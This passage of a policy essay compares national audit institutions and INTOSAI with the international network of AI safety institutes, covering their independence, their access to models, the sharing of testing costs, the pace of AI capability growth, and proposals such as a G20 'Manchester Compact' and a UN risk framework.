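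IDI combines such answers into an index based on the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration. The average was 73 out of 100, and independence had declined for the third survey in a row. Among institutions that answered both surveys, the latest fall was only one point, but the score for access to information fell by three points and the score for financial and administrative autonomy by four. Scores tend to be higher in more democratic countries, so the average for the Network's members may well be above 73. But nine of the 18 cases that IDI opened between 2018 and 2025 in response to threats to an institution's independence were in INTOSAI's European region.

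The law only partly explains how independent an audit institution is. OECD/IDI asked 50 audit institutions what had strengthened and weakened their independence. Informal factors, such as political climate and working relationships, made up 58 per cent of the strengthening factors and 43 per cent of the weakening ones. These percentages reflect the institutions' opinions, not measured effects. OECD/IDI also conclude that interfering with an office does politicians more damage when people trust it, and that attempts to weaken an office often begin with attacks on its credibility.

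AI safety institutes depend on informal protection much more, because most of them have little legal protection.

| Body | Legal basis | Budget | Access to what it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical audit institution | Constitution or statute | Its own, though 74% must first submit it to the finance ministry | A legal right, though fewer than half report full access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Part of its ministry's budget | With the developer's consent |
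| US institute | Direction from the Commerce Secretary | Part of the Commerce Department's budget | Under agreements with individual companies |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | A legal power to evaluate general-purpose models |
| Japan's institute | Government decision | Part of its host agency's budget | With the developer's consent |

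A British minister could change the institute's name and emphasis by announcing the change. Kyle (2025), then the science and technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that he had announced the new name at a security conference in Munich, and that it better reflected the institute's focus on risks to security. Parliament also has little control over the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Britain's auditor general reports to Parliament and could hardly leave a committee waiting that long.

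The US institute is also close to its political leaders. The Commerce Secretary set its current tasks in June 2025, and by November 2026 its staff were informally answering to a White House office. The EU's AI Office has the strongest right of access, but it is part of the European Commission and so is less independent than the European Court of Auditors, which the EU treaties protect.

An institute also has to stay independent of both its government and the developer. METR, a private evaluation organisation, negotiated its access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. An audit institution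 that accepted such terms from a ministry would fall short of the Mexico Declaration, under which auditors decide the content of their own reports.

The institutes can face less political pressure than auditors, who criticise the government that funds them. A British minister has less reason to suppress a bad result about an American company's model than a critical audit of the British government. This advantage is smaller in the United States, where the companies are domestic, and in any country whose ministers hope to attract those companies' investment.

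Some British politicians want to give their institute legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which a member said that the institute had found ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch.

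An institute that could stop a developer would have more power than most auditors, since an audit office that reports to parliament normally cannot stop a ministry's programme. A right of access is the closer parallel, and the auditors' record suggests that it would help but not be enough. Testers also need a developer's engineers to explain a model's settings and supply versions without safeguards, and an engineer who only does what the law requires may not help much. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

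### Testing the same few companies

If Norway's auditors find waste in Norwegian hospitals, that is of little direct use to Kenya's parliament, which needs an audit of Kenyan hospitals. But a test of a widely used AI model could be useful to both countries, because both may use the same model. The British government has said its institute will test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies, according to a statement UK Parliament published in early 2025.

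Dividing the work can therefore save the institutes far more than it could save auditors. A good test of an AI agent needs a human baseline, which requires specialists' time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. At $1 million a set, ten institutes working separately would spend $10 million in total, while sharing one set would reduce each institute's cost from $1 million to $100,000.

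The same arithmetic gives each government a reason to let the others pay. Suppose the set costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 (an invented figure) to each of the ten governments. Together they would gain $3 million, so the set is worth building. But no government would build it alone, because it would spend $1 million to gain $300,000. If the other nine pay, the tenth can save its $100,000 share and still use the results. If every government reasons this way, nobody builds the set and each misses a net gain of $200,000.

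National audit institutions have a milder form of this problem. INTOSAI's 2014 evaluation showed that a few institutions supplied most of the people who wrote its standards. All the others could use those standards, but no institution could skip its own audits because another had done some.

The countries with the most at stake may pay for a test even if nobody else does. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in military alliances, where large members tend to carry a disproportionate share of the cost. Similarly, Singapore, Britain and a few others ran most of the models in the institutes' joint tests. The other members were not necessarily free-riding, since a small institute may lack the staff or computers to do more. Japan's institute planned from the start to use its partners' evaluations, a sensible approach for one country that would work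 poorly if all ten adopted it.

Anyone can use published results, but the institutes could limit free-riding by sharing unpublished test items and results on unreleased models only with members that contribute. A fair scheme would also have to count contributions other than money. Kenya, for example, might write and check tasks in Swahili, which the larger institutes would struggle to do well.

Specialisation has another drawback. *Safer together* (2024), an essay by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, recommends that institutes concentrate on different subjects, but warns that a partner may stop cooperating after a political shift or diplomatic dispute. An institute that had left all its cyber testing to an ally would then have nobody to do it. The White House's short-lived attempt to delay British access to new models shows that the risk exists even between close allies.

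### Ten doublings between congresses

Auditors took decades to agree on their standards, and INTOSAI's congress still meets only every three years. By contrast, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software.

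If that rate continued, there would be ten doublings between one congress and the next:

2^(36 / 3.6) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A model that could do an hour's work at the first congress could do about six months of full-time work at the second. The British institute has found a slower trend in cyber tasks. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, reported that the length of task models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above the trend. Even that rate would mean about 150-fold growth in three years. Either trend could slow, but a rule-making process designed for auditing would be too slow for the tests themselves even if growth were much weaker.

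The Network has been much faster than INTOSAI, but it still took seven months to get from its San Diego meeting to its first guide. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would have nearly quadrupled in that time.

The pace of AI progress also affects the cost of common tests. To keep tasks just beyond what models can do, evaluators would have to lengthen them as fast as time horizons grow, which is about tenfold a year at METR's rate. The 3,200 hours of human baselines would become 32,000 hours a year later, at a cost of more than $10 million. Evaluators may find cheaper methods, but until they do, rapid progress strengthens the case for sharing the work.

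Auditors also have a more settled subject. An auditor who checks whether a ministry paid twice for the same road knows what a correct payment looks like. Britain's institute, by contrast, told the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Institutes can agree on how to report a test, but that would not establish whether a model that passes it is safe.

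### Rivalry and reach

INTOSAI can easily include China and Russia alongside Western countries because no country loses when its neighbour's accounts become more accurate. The Network does not include China, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres regards the capacity to weaponise AI as concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

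Evaluation methods can have military and commercial value, because some would help an attacker and a common standard may favor one country's companies over another's. NIST wrote in February 2026 that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and other governments presumably do the same with less publicity. Audit institutions have national interests too, as the argument over INTOSAI's official languages showed, but they have less at stake, since a delegation that loses a vote on languages only has to pay for translations. A delegation that loses an argument about AI standards may think it has given a rival an advantage.

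China's absence matters less for testing Chinese models whose weights are public, because anyone can test these without Beijing's permission. But the institutes need cooperation to test a Chinese model before its release, or to agree with China on what should happen after an alarming result.

The Network also leaves out most smaller and poorer countries. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Every audit institution that joins INTOSAI already audits a government, whereas a country without testers can add little to a difficult cyber test, though it can add knowledge of languages and local conditions. allAfrica also reports that a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including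 African languages and Caribbean creoles.

### Four views of the Network's future

The American government comes closest to wanting a light technical forum. NIST says it participates to further technical practices, and it wants international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". Such a forum needs no common budget or new legal powers. The main argument for it is that governments that compete over AI can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error. It does little about free-riding, because members are not obliged to do any work for one another.

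Others want the institutes to contribute to formal international standards. Fort (2024) argues that they are well placed to do so because they combine technical expertise with a government mandate and the ability to bring people together. Fort proposes three tracks that could run in parallel: one for the countries that signed the Seoul declaration, one that adds China, and one open to all countries. Formal standards are easier for laws and contracts to refer to, but a body that revises its standards every five years can only standardise the parts of testing that change slowly.

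The Future Society wants a secretariat and wider contacts. It would have the secretariat align research, coordinate joint tests, manage the admission of members and secure funding, and it compares three ways to organise one:

- A secretariat that rotates among members would share influence, but it could lose knowledge and change priorities with each move.
- A permanent secretariat in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect the host of bias.
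- A secretariat within the UN or the OECD would have more legitimacy and could share costs according to national income, but it might react slowly and make companies less willing to provide access.

INTOSAI's committees lost knowledge whenever their chairs changed, which supports the worry about rotation. INTOSAI's secretariat has been in Vienna for decades without Austria dominating the organisation. That is only mild reassurance for the Network, which Britain now coordinates, because Austria has much less to gain from influence over auditing than Britain has from influence over AI.

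The Future Society also suggests working with the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and an AI centre run by China and the other BRICS countries. Groups of countries could form regional institutes, as the European Union has in effect done. These proposals depend most on countries having the same models to test. If all countries use the same models, they all have a reason to help test them, and someone has to divide the work and collect the contributions.

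The most ambitious proposal is an international agency with powers of inspection. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* models such an agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor and harmonise national rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The argument for the agency is that voluntary access is weak and a treaty could replace it with a right of access. But rival powers would also have to accept inspection, and audit institutions offer no precedent for that because they review one another only by consent.

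### The Manchester Compact and the UN call

In November 2026 two proposals moved common testing up to the level of heads of government. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

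- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The same announcement mentions another £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defence, on top of an earlier £200 million, but does not specify the institute's share. The offer of expertise could help countries that have no testers of their own, but it could also give them less reason to train any.

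The G20 would partly solve the Network's lack of reach. All ten of the Network's members except Kenya and Singapore belong to the G20, as does China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) identifies an opportunity for Britain to lead, but adds that the plan needs both the United States and China.

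The guardrail on independent checks does not specify who the experts would be or what right they would have to see a model. Britain's institute has no such right, and the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would therefore be asking other governments to support checks that it cannot yet require at home. The auditors' Lima Declaration is a partial precedent for starting with an international text, but nearly half a century later, most audit institutions lack full access to information.

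Guterres made the UN's proposal on 23 November at a summit in Barbados, where he called on governments to start discussing a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying it. He called for the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also blamed commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry for an uncontrolled race.

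This call for negotiations does not specify an agency or a right of inspection. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it. At the same summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets. A large market could use that condition to obtain the access that most institutes now have to request, but a small country that tried it alone might lose the product.

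The UN's scientific panel can give all countries the same evidence, but the people who can test an unreleased model work mainly for national institutes, private evaluators and the developers themselves. A UN framework would probably have to draw on their methods, including the Network's guide. The Future Society advised the Network to protect its independence and technical focus by working with the UN selectively. UN members outside the Network also have reason to be cautious, since most of them had no part in writing the guide. INTOSAI largely avoided that problem by giving every full member a vote on its standards.
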